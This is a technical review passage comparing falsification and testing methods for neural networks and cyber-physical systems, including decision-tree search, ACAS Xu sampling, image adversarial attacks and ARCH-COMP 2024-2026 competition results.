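| Network | Inputs | Requirement | Random runs that fail | Successes | First sample (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB1 | 2 | $\square_{[0,24]}(b < 20)$ | not given | 5 | 3,183 | 3,211 |
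| SB2 | 1 | $\square_{[0,18]}(b > 90 \vee \lozenge_{[0,6]}\, b < 50)$ | 0% | 0 | – | timeout |
| SB3 | 2 | $(\lozenge_{[6,12]}\, b > 10) \rightarrow (\square_{[18,24]}\, b > -10)$ | 0.05% | 10 | 53 | 65 |
| SB4 | 2 | $\square_{[0,19]}((\square_{[0,5]}\, b_1 \le 20) \vee (\lozenge_{[0,5]}\, b_2 \ge 40))$ | 0% | 10 | 1,951 | 2,044 |
| SB5 | 1 | $\square_{[0,17]}\lozenge_{[0,2]}((\neg\square_{[0,1]}\, b_1 \ge 9) \vee (\square_{[1,5]}\, b_2 \ge 9))$ | 0% | 0 | – | timeout |

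The number of inputs does not explain the failures. In the competition's format, each input lies between 0 and 1 and can change at most every 6 seconds over a 24-second run, so four numbers describe it. If Kundu and colleagues used the same format, SB2 and SB5 have the smallest search spaces of the five, with four numbers each instead of eight. Trying every combination of ten values per number would take only 10,000 runs for each benchmark.

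The complexity of the requirements does not explain the failures either. DTFal falsified SB4's requirement every time, although it nests one temporal operator inside another, but falsified SB1's only half the time. SB1 has the simplest requirement, with a robustness value of 20 minus the highest output.

The rarity of violations fits the results better. Compared with SB3, DTFal spent about 37 times as long on the first sample for SB4 and 60 times as long for SB1. Kundu and colleagues kept each sample as small as they could while still succeeding, so smaller samples were presumably not enough. Random sampling seems to have been mostly responsible for finding violations on these networks, as it was on the navigation benchmark NAV1. If so, the timeouts on SB2 and SB5 would mean that violations are rarer still, or that the sampled points with the lowest robustness values were far from any violation.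 Measuring the robustness value along a straight line from a near miss to a known counterexample would help to distinguish these explanations.

The time limit may account for some of the failures on SB1. A successful trial spent 53 of its 60 minutes on the first sample, so a slightly slower trial would have run out of time before searching any boxes.

NNFal supports only SB1's requirement, and it failed on that one too because PGD ran out of memory and Nnenum ran out of time. Its surrogate was a feedforward network trained on 50,000 rows, while every other system had at least 3.5 million. Training one network to copy another is also oddly indirect when the tester has the original. An LSTM is differentiable, so a gradient attack could work on it directly, but FlexiFal treats every system as a black box.

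### Sampling the ACAS Xu networks

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are much easier to search by sampling. Each has five inputs: the distance to an intruding aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the option with the lowest score becomes the advice. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which of the 45 networks applies.

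In 2021, *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, by Das and colleagues, introduced a search tool called FFN and tried it on these networks with ten safety properties. Property 2, for instance, concerns a distant, slow intruder and requires that "clear of conflict" not have the highest score, which would make it the least recommended advice. FFN turns this into an optimisation problem, maximising the "clear of conflict" score, and works as follows:

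1. Draw 150 random inputs from the current box, which at first is the whole allowed input space, and run the network on each. Stop if one violates the property.
2. Pick one of the best inputs so far and one input variable, both at random.
3. For each poor input, move one side of the box to a random position between the poor input and the good one, measured along the chosen variable.
4. Repeat with the smaller box. If every side becomes shorter than $10^{-6}$, start again with a new random seed, up to a limit of 60 seconds.

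Das and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose output must stay below 15 for $x_1$ between 4 and 6 and $x_2$ between 1 and 5. Three samples, (4, 2), (6, 4) and (5, 4), give outputs of 8, 14 and 13. The best sample is (6, 4), whose output is closest to 15, and the method chooses $x_1$ as the variable to restrict. The other two samples raise the lower limit on $x_1$ to 5 and then to 6. The next sample from the smaller box, (6, 5), gives 16 and violates the property.

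FFN resembles DTFal with many refits and a single leaf. Both methods search a box around a good sample, but FFN places its cuts at random. A badly placed cut wastes little time because an ACAS Xu network runs in a fraction of a millisecond.

FFN's objective is cruder than a robustness value. A violation of property 2 requires the "clear of conflict" score to exceed the other four, but FFN maximises that score alone. An input that raises all five scores equally therefore improves the objective without bringing the search closer to a violation. Maximising the gap between "clear of conflict" and the highest other score would avoid this.

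FFN found a violation in every case where Nnenum had reported one. The comparison is limited to Nnenum's published results, which cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. Property 2 failed on 43 networks, properties 3 and 4 on three each, and properties 7 and 8 on the one network tested for each.

Das and colleagues ran FFN 100 times per case and reported times for the 43 cases in which it succeeded in more than 90 runs. FFN was faster than Nnenum in 40 of them and faster than the verifier Neurify in 41. On property 2 for one network, FFN took half a second, Neurify 6 seconds and Nnenum 50. The selection of cases favors FFN because it leaves out eight violations that FFN found less reliably.

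Many of these violations seem to have been easy to find. For properties 3 and 4, the first random input was a violation on all three unsafe networks. In 25 of the 43 cases, FFN needed at most 150 samples on average. It draws its first 150 samples before shrinking the box, so plain random sampling would probably have done about as well in those cases. Shrinking the box may matter more in the hard cases, the hardest of which took 69,740 samples and 19 seconds on average, but Das and colleagues do not compare FFN with random sampling.

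These timings are from 2021, on a laptop processor and against the verifiers of that time, so they are weak evidence of how FFN would compare with current verifiers. The sample counts do not depend on the hardware.

### Trees over neuron states

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) used decision trees on an ACAS Xu network for nearly the opposite purpose, looking for conditions under which the network is guaranteed to give a particular output. Their trees also differ in that they split on whether each neuron in a chosen hidden layer is on or off.

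A small example network from the paper has two inputs and two neurons in the first hidden layer. The first neuron is on when $x_1 - x_2 > 0$ and the second when $x_1 + x_2 > 0$. The tree has to predict whether the network outputs class 1.

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
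| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |

The path "first on, second off" leads only to class 1, so it becomes a candidate rule. The path "both on" leads to both classes, so the method discards it. In input space, the rule covers the wedge where $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. An ordinary CART tree could only approximate the wedge's diagonal sides.

A rule that fits the data may still fail on other inputs, so Gopinath and colleagues pass it to Reluplex, a solver that either proves that the rule holds for all inputs or returns a counterexample. If the proof fails, they add conditions on more neurons in the same layer and try again.

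For the ACAS Xu network, they recorded the neuron states for 384,221 inputs and fitted a tree to each layer in about 45 seconds. One rule at the fifth of six hidden layers covered 109,417 of the inputs, and the network's advice for all of them was "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved a strengthened version of the rule within five minutes.

Such a rule can split a long proof into two shorter ones. The first shows that every input in the required region produces the neuron pattern, and the second shows that the pattern always leads to the right advice. For one requirement about distant intruders, the two parts together took seven minutes, while a direct proof took 31. For a second requirement, a direct proof had not finished after 12 hours. Gopinath and colleagues divided it into many parallel jobs, run in two batches. The first batch took an hour, and the longest job in the second took 2 hours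 and 10 minutes. Because the jobs ran in parallel, the total computing time was higher than these figures.

The tree gave Gopinath and colleagues a promising starting point, but the rule they proved was less compact than a short tree path. To make the first of these proofs work, they had to fix the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

These trees would be hard to use to guide falsification. Unlike a path in DTFal's tree, a path over neuron states gives no limits on the inputs to sample from. Finding an input that follows the path requires either the network's weights and a solver, or a large supply of inputs to filter. A counterexample to a rule may also be harmless, since it only shows that the neuron pattern does not guarantee the output, and the input might lie outside the region that the safety requirement covers.

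### Why ten cuts do little to an image

An image classifier has far more inputs than an ACAS Xu network. Each MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and the usual requirement is local robustness, which limits the change to each pixel. Kundu and colleagues did not test DTFal on an image classifier, and Gopinath and colleagues' trees for MNIST split on neurons instead of pixels. The comparison below is therefore based on arithmetic instead of a direct experiment.

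Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixels with the same weight $w > 0$ for each:

$$s(x) = w\,(x_1 + x_2 + \cdots + x_{784})$$

An attacker tries to lower the score by changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. A signed-gradient step, as in FGSM, lowers every pixel by $\varepsilon$ and the score by $784\,\varepsilon w$. A path of depth ten restricts at most ten pixels, so those pixels can lower the score by at most $10\,\varepsilon w$. If each cut only confines a pixel to the lower half of its range, they lower the score by $5\,\varepsilon w$ on average.

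The other 774 pixels still vary when DTFal draws random images from the box. If their changes are uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, they cancel on average and leave a standard deviation of

$$\varepsilon w \sqrt{774/3} \approx 16\,\varepsilon w$$

Random variation in the free pixels is larger than the effect of the path. Even the best of 1,000 images from the box would lower the score by only about $62\,\varepsilon w$, or 8% of what a single gradient step achieves.

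CART would also have difficulty choosing the cuts, because splitting one pixel's range in half removes about 0.096% of the variance in the score, while dividing 1,000 images into two groups at random removes about 0.1% on average. CART picks the best of about 783,000 candidate cuts, so much of the variance removed by the chosen cut would be due to chance.

The tree's disadvantage relative to a gradient step grows with the number of inputs that matter. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so a path of depth ten can set both a lower and an upper limit on each. The same calculation gives the gradient step a fourfold advantage for the 40 input values of the chasing-cars benchmark and a 78-fold advantage for MNIST.

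Equal weights are the least favourable case for a tree. If ten pixels each had 100 times the weight of any other, fixing those ten would achieve 1,000 of a possible 1,774 units, or 56%, and CART would find them easily. The argument also fails when the requirement limits how many pixels may change instead of how far each may move, because if only ten may change, a gradient attack has to choose ten too.

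Real classifiers are nonlinear, so the slopes change as the image changes, and a single large step may lower the score by much less than calculated. PGD allows for this by taking repeated small steps, but a tree fitted to random images has no similar way to follow the slope through hundreds of dimensions.

A tree could do better if its columns described the whole image instead of single pixels. With a column for average brightness, one cut could shift all 784 pixels together. Gopinath and colleagues provide some evidence that trees can use learned features in this way. They fitted a tree to the states of 4,608 neurons in an early layer of an accurate MNIST network and kept the rules that were right on at least 98% of a validation set. When an image matched a rule, they used the rule's label and skipped the rest of the network. Accuracy fell from 99.43% to 99.03%, and running time fell by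 22%.

Predicting a label from features is only half of the problem, because a search also needs to turn the features back into an image. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, do this with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. Their attack changes the code $z_s$ of the original image $x_0$ to a new code $z$. It then adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the original:

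$$x = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_s)$$

where $G$ is the network that reconstructs images. This keeps details of the original that the autoencoder would lose. A tree could split on the numbers in such a code, and each cut would then affect many pixels. Khine and colleagues use a geometric search instead of a tree, so their results show only that searching a shorter code can help.

### Attacks that only query the network

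A tester who has a network's weights can compute gradients, and so has little reason to use a tree on images. The choice is less obvious when the tester can only query the network, perhaps because a supplier keeps it secret. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes the main kinds of attack for that situation.

A score-based attack changes the image slightly and estimates the gradient from the resulting changes in the probabilities that the network assigns to each class. Measuring the slope for each input value separately, with one query on each side of the current value, would take 1,568 queries for an MNIST image and about 301,000 for a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, which has 150,528 values. Practical attacks therefore estimate the gradient from fewer queries. A network's owner can hinder these attacks by rounding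 the probabilities or adding noise, as Lee and colleagues note, but an owner who wants a fair test can leave the probabilities unchanged.

A decision-based attack uses only the network's final label. It usually starts from an image that the network already mislabels and moves it towards the original until the label is about to change. It then adds small random changes, records which ones leave the image mislabelled, and averages them to estimate the direction of the boundary. It uses that estimate to find a mislabelled image closer to the original, then repeats the process. Lee and colleagues say that such attacks often need up to tens of thousands of queries.

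Khine and colleagues compared several decision-based attacks at 1,000 to 10,000 queries, on 200 images per network. They measured the size of each change to an image as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With HSJA, an established pixel-based attack, the average size on one scene classifier fell from 16.3 after 1,000 queries to 5.8 after 10,000. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, the average was still 28.4 after 10,000 queries.

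Their own attack uses the search method of CGBA, an earlier pixel-based attack, but searches over the autoencoder's codes. After 1,000 queries to an ImageNet classifier, the changed images had a structural similarity of 0.977 to the originals, where 1 means identical. CGBA reached 0.682 after 1,000 queries and 0.892 after 10,000. Structural similarity penalises the grainy noise that pixel attacks produce, so part of this gap may reflect the kind of change rather than its size.

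A transfer attack trains a substitute network, attacks it with gradients, and tries the resulting image on the real network. NNFal has the same structure, with a simulator in place of the real network. Lee and colleagues note that building a substitute for a network trained on something as complex as ImageNet takes a lot of computation, and that the substitute's training data must closely resemble the real network's. The data requirement is less of a problem for a cyber-physical system, because the tester can generate training data by running the system. Khine and colleagues add that an image that fools the substitute may not fool the real network.

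| Method | Access needed | Queries | Inputs in those tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTFal | robustness value of each run | about 170 (chasing cars), 400 (F-16) | 40 and 3 | a box to search and any violations in it |
| FFN, 2021 | output scores | 1 to 69,740 on average | 5 | one violating input |
| Score-based attack | class probabilities | 1,568 for one full gradient (calculated) | 784 | one image |
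| Decision-based attack | labels | 1,000 to 10,000 | 150,528 | one image |
| Transfer attack | similar training data, and labels to check the result | one per candidate, plus any used for training | varies | one image |

The query counts are for different tasks. DTFal and FFN can stop at any violation within the allowed ranges. A decision-based attack starts with an image that the network already misclassifies and uses its queries to bring that image closer to the original. DTFal's low counts therefore don't suggest that it would beat these attacks on images, and the arithmetic above suggests it would do much worse.

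The tester's access to the network's outputs also matters. DTFal could use the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score as a robustness value, which requires the same information as a score-based attack. With only predicted labels, CART would have no differences in robustness to split on until the sample happened to include an error.

The tree's remaining advantage is that it gives a region. But the region limits only ten of the 784 pixels, so nearly all the images in it may be harmless. Gopinath and colleagues obtained a much more informative region by using the network's weights. They began with an image of a 1 that their MNIST network labelled as a 2 and recorded which neurons were on. The network is linear when this pattern of neurons is fixed, so they could use linear programming to find a range for every pixel such that every image in the resulting box gets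 the same wrong label. DTFal's boxes lack this guarantee, but Gopinath and colleagues' method needs a known failure to start from.

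## Results in the ARCH-COMP competition, 2024 to 2026

ARCH-COMP, the yearly Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems competition, compares falsification tools on the same requirements and with the same limit on simulations. Seven to ten tools took part in its falsification category each year from 2024 to 2026.

### Rules and benchmarks

Each team runs its own tool on its own computers. A tool gets ten trials per requirement, each with at most 1,500 simulations, and the team submits the inputs it found. Since 2021 the organisers have replayed these inputs with a separate checker, which tests whether each input stays within the allowed ranges and violates the requirement. Khandait and colleagues publish the falsification rate, the number of successes the checker confirmed, and the mean and median number of simulations over the successful trials. They include uniform random search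 as a baseline.

An unconfirmed result can still be correct. The checker rejected some of ARIsTEO's inputs for the engine benchmark because the throttle was exactly 61.2, which the rules forbid. The true values were slightly lower, but the export to a text file had rounded them up.

The competition has two input formats. In the free format, teams choose how to describe the input signals. The constrained format fixes the number of intervals and holds each input constant within an interval. The format can greatly affect how hard a requirement is to falsify. For example, one requirement is that the car stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Random search found a violation in one of ten trials in the free format and in all ten in the constrained format, where it needed about 20 simulations on average. FlexiFal supports only the constrained format, so the comparisons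 below use that format unless otherwise noted.

| Benchmark | System | What the tester controls |
|---|---|---|
| AT | automatic transmission with four gears | throttle and brake, changing at most every 5 s |
| AFC | controller for an engine's air-fuel ratio | throttle in 10 intervals, one constant engine speed |
| NN | neural network that positions a levitating magnet | target position in 3 intervals |
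| CC | five cars in a line, the last four automatic | first car's throttle and brake in 20 intervals |
| F16 | ground-collision avoidance for a fighter | three starting angles |
| SC | steam condenser with a neural-network controller | steam flow in 20 intervals |
| PM | pacemaker | desired lower heart rate in 5 intervals |
| SB | five synthetic neural networks, new in 2025 | one or two signals, changing at most every 6 s |

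In the *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report*, Khandait, Formica and colleagues (2024) write that they set the engine benchmark's limits to make falsification possible but reasonably hard. They constructed the chasing-cars requirements artificially to study how formula complexity affects the search. The competition therefore mostly measures how quickly tools find violations that exist, and it gives little information about what a failed search means on a system that may be safe.

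### How the rival tools choose their next simulation

ARIsTEO and FReaK both fit a surrogate of the system's dynamics. ARIsTEO uses system identification, which fits a short formula to recorded inputs and outputs. For one input $u$ and one output $y$, its competition settings give

$$y(t) = a_1 y(t-1) + a_2 y(t-2) + b_1 u(t-2) + b_2 u(t-3)$$

ARIsTEO uses a simple formula as its surrogate. It fits the formula's coefficients to a single simulation, then searches, checks and refits in the usual loop. Such a simple formula can mislead the search. In 2026, ARIsTEO falsified AT6b, a transmission requirement, in four of ten trials, while random search falsified it in all ten.

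FReaK also fits a linear model, but it first passes the system's state through up to 20 nonlinear functions. With $z_k$ for the list of their values at step $k$, it fits matrices $A$ and $B$ so that

$$z_{k+1} \approx A z_k + B u_k$$

A nonlinear system can behave almost linearly in these new variables, which is called Koopman linearisation. FReaK then computes which states the linear model can reach and writes the STL requirement as linear constraints. Some variables in these constraints are whole numbers because they stand for choices, such as which side of an "or" holds. An integer-programming solver finds the surrogate run with the lowest robustness, and FReaK tries that run's input on the real system. It refits the model after each failed attempt.

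FalCAuN learns an automaton, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. On the transmission benchmark, it chooses every two seconds from six inputs, which combine a throttle value of 0, 50 or 100 with a brake value of 0 or 325. FalCAuN runs sequences of these inputs on the simulator, builds an automaton that reproduces the outputs, and uses a model checker to look for a path that violates the requirement. It can reuse the automaton for other requirements, much as NNFal reuses its network.

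FalCAuN competes only in the free format. It can use only a few input values, but these include full throttle, which suits AT1, the speed limit of 120. It falsified AT1 after 448 simulations, while random search found nothing. FalCAuN's correction for coarse time steps works only when temporal operators aren't nested. On CC4, whose formula nests three temporal operators, it reported ten successes, but the organisers could not confirm them.

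CRLFal, new in 2026, comes from Gon, Kundu and Ray, who also built FlexiFal. It uses reinforcement learning to choose the input step by step during a run. One neural network proposes the next input from the system's current state, and another estimates how much reward will follow.

CRLFal rewards each input according to how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation, an approach called causation-aware learning. The robustness value of the run so far does not always reflect the latest inputs. For example, if a car with a speed limit of 120 reaches 110 and then slows down, the value stays at 10 until the car exceeds 110 again. CRLFal used at most 100 simulations per trial, far below the competition's limit.

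GLLMPro, the other new tool in 2026, uses GPT-5, a large language model, to propose inputs. Its prompt contains the requirement, a description of the system's inputs and outputs, and the robustness values of earlier tests. The model returns up to eight candidates at a time. GLLMPro discards duplicates and inputs outside the allowed ranges, simulates the rest, and adds their robustness values to the next prompt. Only simulated candidates count towards the limit.

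### DTFal on the 2024 data

In 2024 the FlexiFal team entered NNFal, which could attempt only the three requirements AT1, AT6c and CC1. Its simulation counts left out the runs used to train the network. Kundu and colleagues later ran DTFal on the competition's requirements and added its results to the 2024 data for the comparison in their paper, so the DTFal figures did not come from that year's competition.

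DTFal needed 170 simulations on average to falsify CC1, which requires the gap between the last two cars to stay at or below 40 for 100 seconds. Random search needed about 16, roughly a tenth as many, and FReaK needed three.

FReaK probably has two advantages on CC1. It learns from every step of a run, while DTFal gets one robustness value per run, so three runs of 20 time steps give FReaK 60 examples of how the cars move and DTFal three rows of training data. FReaK's surrogate is also linear, which should suit the chasing cars because Kundu and colleagues classify them as a system with linear dynamics.

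FReaK does not perform best on every benchmark. On AT54, which requires the car to stay in fourth gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, FReaK used 103 simulations, while random search used 48. FReaK was the only tool in Kundu and colleagues' comparison to falsify CC4 in all ten trials, but it took 1,350 simulations on average.

Another 2024 entrant, OD, uses trees to help a different kind of search. It generates candidate inputs with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into data resembling its training examples. Half the time, OD simulates a randomly chosen candidate; otherwise, it simulates the one with the lowest robustness value predicted by a random forest. OD then trains on the new run and repeats the process.

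On CC1, OD needed 61 simulations and DTFal needed 170; on CC5, OD needed 56 and DTFal needed 523. DTFal was more reliable on CCx, which requires neighbouring cars to stay more than 7.5 apart, with ten successes to OD's two. These results show that a tree-based surrogate can choose among individual candidates, without random sampling from a leaf's box. It is unclear how much the forest contributed, because the diffusion model also learns to favour inputs with low robustness values.

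### DTFal against random search and the newest tools

FlexiFal entered DTFal in 2025 and 2026. For the transmission, engine and car requirements, its figures are almost identical in the two years and the random baseline is the same, so the 2026 entry appears to reuse the 2025 runs.

The table gives each 2026 result as successes out of ten, confirmed successes, and mean simulations over successful trials. A dash in the middle position means the organisers report no confirmation count.

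| Requirement | Random search | DTFal | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed below 120 | 0 / 0 | no result | 10 / 10 / 30.7 | 10 / 10 / 1 |
| AT53: stay in third gear for 2.5 s | 10 / 10 / 1.5 | 10 / – / 75 | 10 / 10 / 13 | 10 / 10 / 1.7 |
| AT6b: low speed if the engine turns slowly | 10 / 10 / 472 | 10 / – / 265 | 10 / 10 / 53.3 | 9 / 9 / 317 |
| AFC27: small fuel error after throttle changes | 0 / – | 10 / 8 / 32.6 | no result | 10 / 10 / 1.3 |
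| AFC33: small fuel error at high throttle | 0 / – | 10 / 10 / 170 | no result | no success listed |
| CC1: last gap at most 40 | 10 / 10 / 16.4 | 10 / 10 / 192 | 10 / 10 / 5.1 | 10 / 10 / 2.4 |
| CC5: nested condition on two gaps | 10 / 10 / 37.4 | 10 / 10 / 450 | 10 / 10 / 4.5 | 7 / 7 / 251 |
| CCx: all gaps above 7.5 | 6 / 6 / 397 | 10 / 10 / 1,100 | 10 / 10 / 39.8 | no result |

DTFal succeeded in every trial on all 16 transmission, engine and car requirements for which it has results. But random search also succeeded in every trial on 13 of them, and it used fewer simulations than DTFal on 10 of those 13. Both used about 75 simulations on AT52.

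DTFal used fewer simulations only on AT6b and AT6c, and chance could explain both differences. The number of random runs before the first violation has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so an average over ten trials has a standard error of roughly a third of its value. On AT6b, the standard error is about 150 simulations, and DTFal used 207 fewer. On AT6c, it used only 72 fewer.

The three remaining requirements, AFC27, AFC33 and CCx, offer better evidence for DTFal because random search often or always failed. The advantage on CCx is modest. If someone repeated random trials until one succeeded, the expected cost would be

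$$\frac{6 \times 397 + 4 \times 1500}{6} \approx 1{,}397$$

simulations, compared with 1,100 for DTFal.

DTFal's disadvantage on easy requirements again comes mostly from its initial sample. For example, random search usually falsifies AT53 on the first or second run, while DTFal used 75 runs.

CRLFal, a newer method from the same team as FlexiFal, did better than DTFal on all 13 requirements that both falsified in the table of constrained results. It also falsified CC4 in eight trials. For the transmission and the chasing cars, CRLFal needs far fewer simulations than DTFal.

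It is less clear how much of CRLFal's success comes from learning. On CC5 it needed 4.5 simulations on average. If it chooses one input per five-second interval, it makes about 90 choices in those simulations, fewer than two training batches of 64. An untrained network probably produces similar inputs at every step, and a steady throttle may violate CC5 more often than 20 unrelated random values do. Comparing CRLFal with random inputs that stay constant throughout each run would test this explanation.

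GLLMPro's results depended strongly on the requirement. It falsified AT1 with its first simulation in all ten trials, probably because full throttle is an obvious guess for exceeding a speed limit. On the pacemaker it needed about five simulations, while random search succeeded in only six trials and took 576 on average. But on CC5 and several transmission requirements it did worse than random search. It is harder to tell from CC5's formula which inputs would violate it.

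The prompts keep the benchmarks' original signal names, so the language model can use general knowledge about throttles and speeds. Its training data may also have included these public benchmarks or solutions to them. Renaming the signals would show how much GLLMPro depends on familiar names, and new benchmarks would better test whether it relies on memorized solutions.

### Checking F16, AFC33 and AT1

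Kundu and colleagues cite F16 and AFC33 as requirements that DTFal can falsify but most other tools cannot. They treat a blank cell in the competition data as a failure, but Khandait and colleagues explain in the 2025 report that a blank cell can also mean that the tool does not support the benchmark or that its team did not run the experiment.

In Kundu and colleagues' table, a tool called Moonlight also falsified F16 in all ten trials, using 21 simulations on average against DTFal's 372. The F16 entry for Ψ-TaLiRo, a toolbox that uses Bayesian optimisation, is blank in that table, but the 2025 report lists ten successes for it, with an average of 123 simulations. Ψ-TaLiRo's figures on the car benchmarks are nearly the same in both sources, so the blank probably reflects missing data rather than a failure.

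The 2025 report also lists an F16 entry, apparently FReaK's, that needed only one simulation. In 2026, three other entries averaged 46, 123 and 147 simulations, while DTFal averaged 389. F16 is therefore weak evidence that DTFal finds violations that other tools miss.

The organisers have not confirmed any of these results, because their checker did not support F16 in 2025 or 2026. The results still seem unlikely to be false, since several teams found violations independently and DTFal simulates the real system before it reports a counterexample. The organisers also did not run the random baseline on F16 in 2025, so that year's results don't show whether DTFal needed its decision tree.

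The evidence for DTFal is stronger on AFC33. The organisers confirmed all ten of DTFal's counterexamples in both years, while ARIsTEO, random search and Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian optimisation found none. But ForeSee, which tackles the scale problem by working on one part of the formula at a time, also falsified AFC33, with its first simulation in every trial.

DTFal's results on AFC33 are also hard to reconcile with those of the random baseline. The baseline's ten failed trials amount to 15,000 random runs without a violation, so the true share of failing inputs is unlikely to exceed 0.02%. Yet Kundu and colleagues report that DTFal succeeded in all ten trials, with an average of 21 simulations. If the tree's box covered a twentieth of the input space and still contained every violation, only 0.4% of the inputs in the box would fail. Running 21 simulations inside it would then have about an 8%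 chance of finding a violation, so ten successes in a row would be almost impossible.

The teams probably used different set-ups, as other engine results also suggest. For AFC27, random search found no violation in 15,000 runs, yet Part-X estimated in the same competition that at least 59% of inputs violate the requirement. For AFC29, the random baseline implies that about 4% of inputs fail, while Kundu and colleagues measured 7.95% and Part-X estimated at least 23%. The organisers confirmed none of Part-X's counterexamples for these two requirements. The confirmed inputs show that DTFal can falsify AFC33, but AFC33 may be much easier to falsify than the random baseline suggests.

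Kundu and colleagues' main results list a timeout for DTFal on AT1, but their comparison with other tools gives DTFal a falsification rate of ten, with no simulation count. FlexiFal has no AT1 result in the 2025 or 2026 competition, which is consistent with the timeout. The rate of ten is probably a mistake, perhaps left over from NNFal's 2024 entry.

The competition results differ from the paper's in other ways. Kundu and colleagues report that DTFal falsified CC2 in all ten trials, but FlexiFal has no CC2 result in either year. Runs on the synthetic network SB5 timed out in the paper, but FlexiFal has nine confirmed successes on it in the 2025 competition. These took 4,000 simulations on average, well above the limit of 1,500.

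### What the simulation counts leave out

Like NNFal's times, the competition's averages leave out failed trials. On CCx, ATheNA averaged 47 simulations over its three successful trials, compared with DTFal's 1,100. If ATheNA's seven failed trials each used the full 1,500 simulations, someone who kept restarting it would need about 3,550 simulations per success. On CC5, the same calculation raises GLLMPro's average from 251 to about 894, twice DTFal's 450.

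Not every team seems to have calculated its averages in the same way. Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian optimisation succeeded in one of ten trials on CC4, with a reported mean of 1,387.3 simulations and a median of 1,500. The mean and median of a single trial would be equal, so these figures must include failures. If each of the nine failures counts as 1,500, the successful trial took about 373 simulations. Ψ-TaLiRo therefore looks slower in the competition's tables than it would under the stated rule.

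Settings also make a large difference. DTFal's developers tuned its sample sizes by trial and error. On AFC29, it used 21 simulations in their paper and 200 in the competition. On CCx, it used 469 in the paper and 1,100 in the competition. A smaller sample could therefore have changed how DTFal compared with another tool.

ATheNA depends even more on knowledge of each problem. Its team studied every model and wrote a separate scoring function for every requirement. For F16, the function rewards a large starting roll and a low starting pitch. An engineer who knows a system well could do the same, but the result partly reflects the engineer's knowledge. OD's team used the same settings on all benchmarks, although they tuned them by hand for good overall performance.

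Simulation counts do not depend on the speed of each team's computer, but they leave out the time a tool spends between simulations. In that time, FReaK fits a model and solves an integer program, and GLLMPro waits for a language model, while DTFal only fits a tree and samples from a box. In 2024 the organisers removed a column that compared simulation time with total time because teams had calculated it differently, and they had not restored it by 2026.

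On CC1, DTFal took 95 seconds in all. FReaK's three simulations would take under two seconds on the same computer, so FReaK would be faster overall only if its other calculations took less than about 93 seconds. If each simulation took an hour, DTFal would need a week, and FReaK would need three hours plus the time for its calculations.

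## Decision trees inside an evolutionary search for braking failures

The idea of using a decision tree to predict where a system will fail, then testing it there, is older than FlexiFal. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues used it to look for situations in which a car's automated emergency braking fails to protect a pedestrian. Their algorithm, NSGAII-DT, combines a decision tree with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly selects the most dangerous scenarios from a population and varies them to produce new ones.

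### What makes a braking scenario critical

The braking system has a sensor that tracks objects in a cone-shaped field of view, a camera component that decides whether an object is a pedestrian, and a brake controller. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran it in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, where each scenario took 1.2 minutes on average.

Nine variables describe a scenario. Precipitation, fog, road shape and visibility stay fixed during a run. The other five are the car's initial speed (1 to 90 km/h), the pedestrian's speed (1 to 18 km/h), the two coordinates of the pedestrian's starting position, and the pedestrian's walking direction. The variables constrain each other. For example, visibility must be at its maximum when there is no fog, and the road shape determines where the pedestrian may start.

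A scenario is critical, and so counts as a counterexample, when

$$F_1 < 0.5\ \text{m} \ \wedge\ v > 0.5 \ \wedge\ F_2 > 30\ \text{km/h}$$

Here $F_1$ is the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the car's field of view, $v$ is the certainty of the camera's pedestrian detection, and $F_2$ is the car's speed when it hits the pedestrian, or −1 if there is no collision. In a critical scenario, the system has detected the pedestrian but the car still hits them at speed.

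The search treats these quantities as three separate fitness functions, minimising $F_1$ and maximising $v$ and $F_2$. This avoids the scale problem from the first section, because a collision speed several km/h too low cannot hide an improvement in the certainty, which ranges only from 0 to 1.

NSGA-II, the evolutionary algorithm inside NSGAII-DT, compares scenarios by dominance. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on all three functions and better on at least one. NSGA-II favours scenarios that no other scenario dominates, so a slow collision with near-certain detection can survive alongside a fast collision with uncertain detection.

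### How the tree and the evolution alternate

NSGAII-DT works as follows:

1. Simulate a varied starting population, which had 100 scenarios in the experiment. It covers as many pairs of values of the fixed variables as possible, and its speeds, positions and directions are spread far apart.
2. Evolve this population for five generations over the whole input space.
3. Label every scenario so far as critical or non-critical, and fit a classification tree to the labels with CART.
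4. Select the leaves in which more than half the scenarios are critical.
5. Run NSGA-II for five generations in each selected leaf, starting from the scenarios already there and keeping new ones within the leaf's limits.
6. Add the new scenarios to the data and return to step 3, until time runs out.

In step 2, the evolutionary search may find critical scenarios that can be used to fit the first tree, whereas DTFal fits its first tree to random runs. However, if no leaf has a critical majority, step 5 has no region to search.

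The trees are also much smaller than DTFal's. CART does not split a group that holds less than 10% of the scenarios, and in the experiment each tree had one to three critical leaves.

### One round on a tree with three splits

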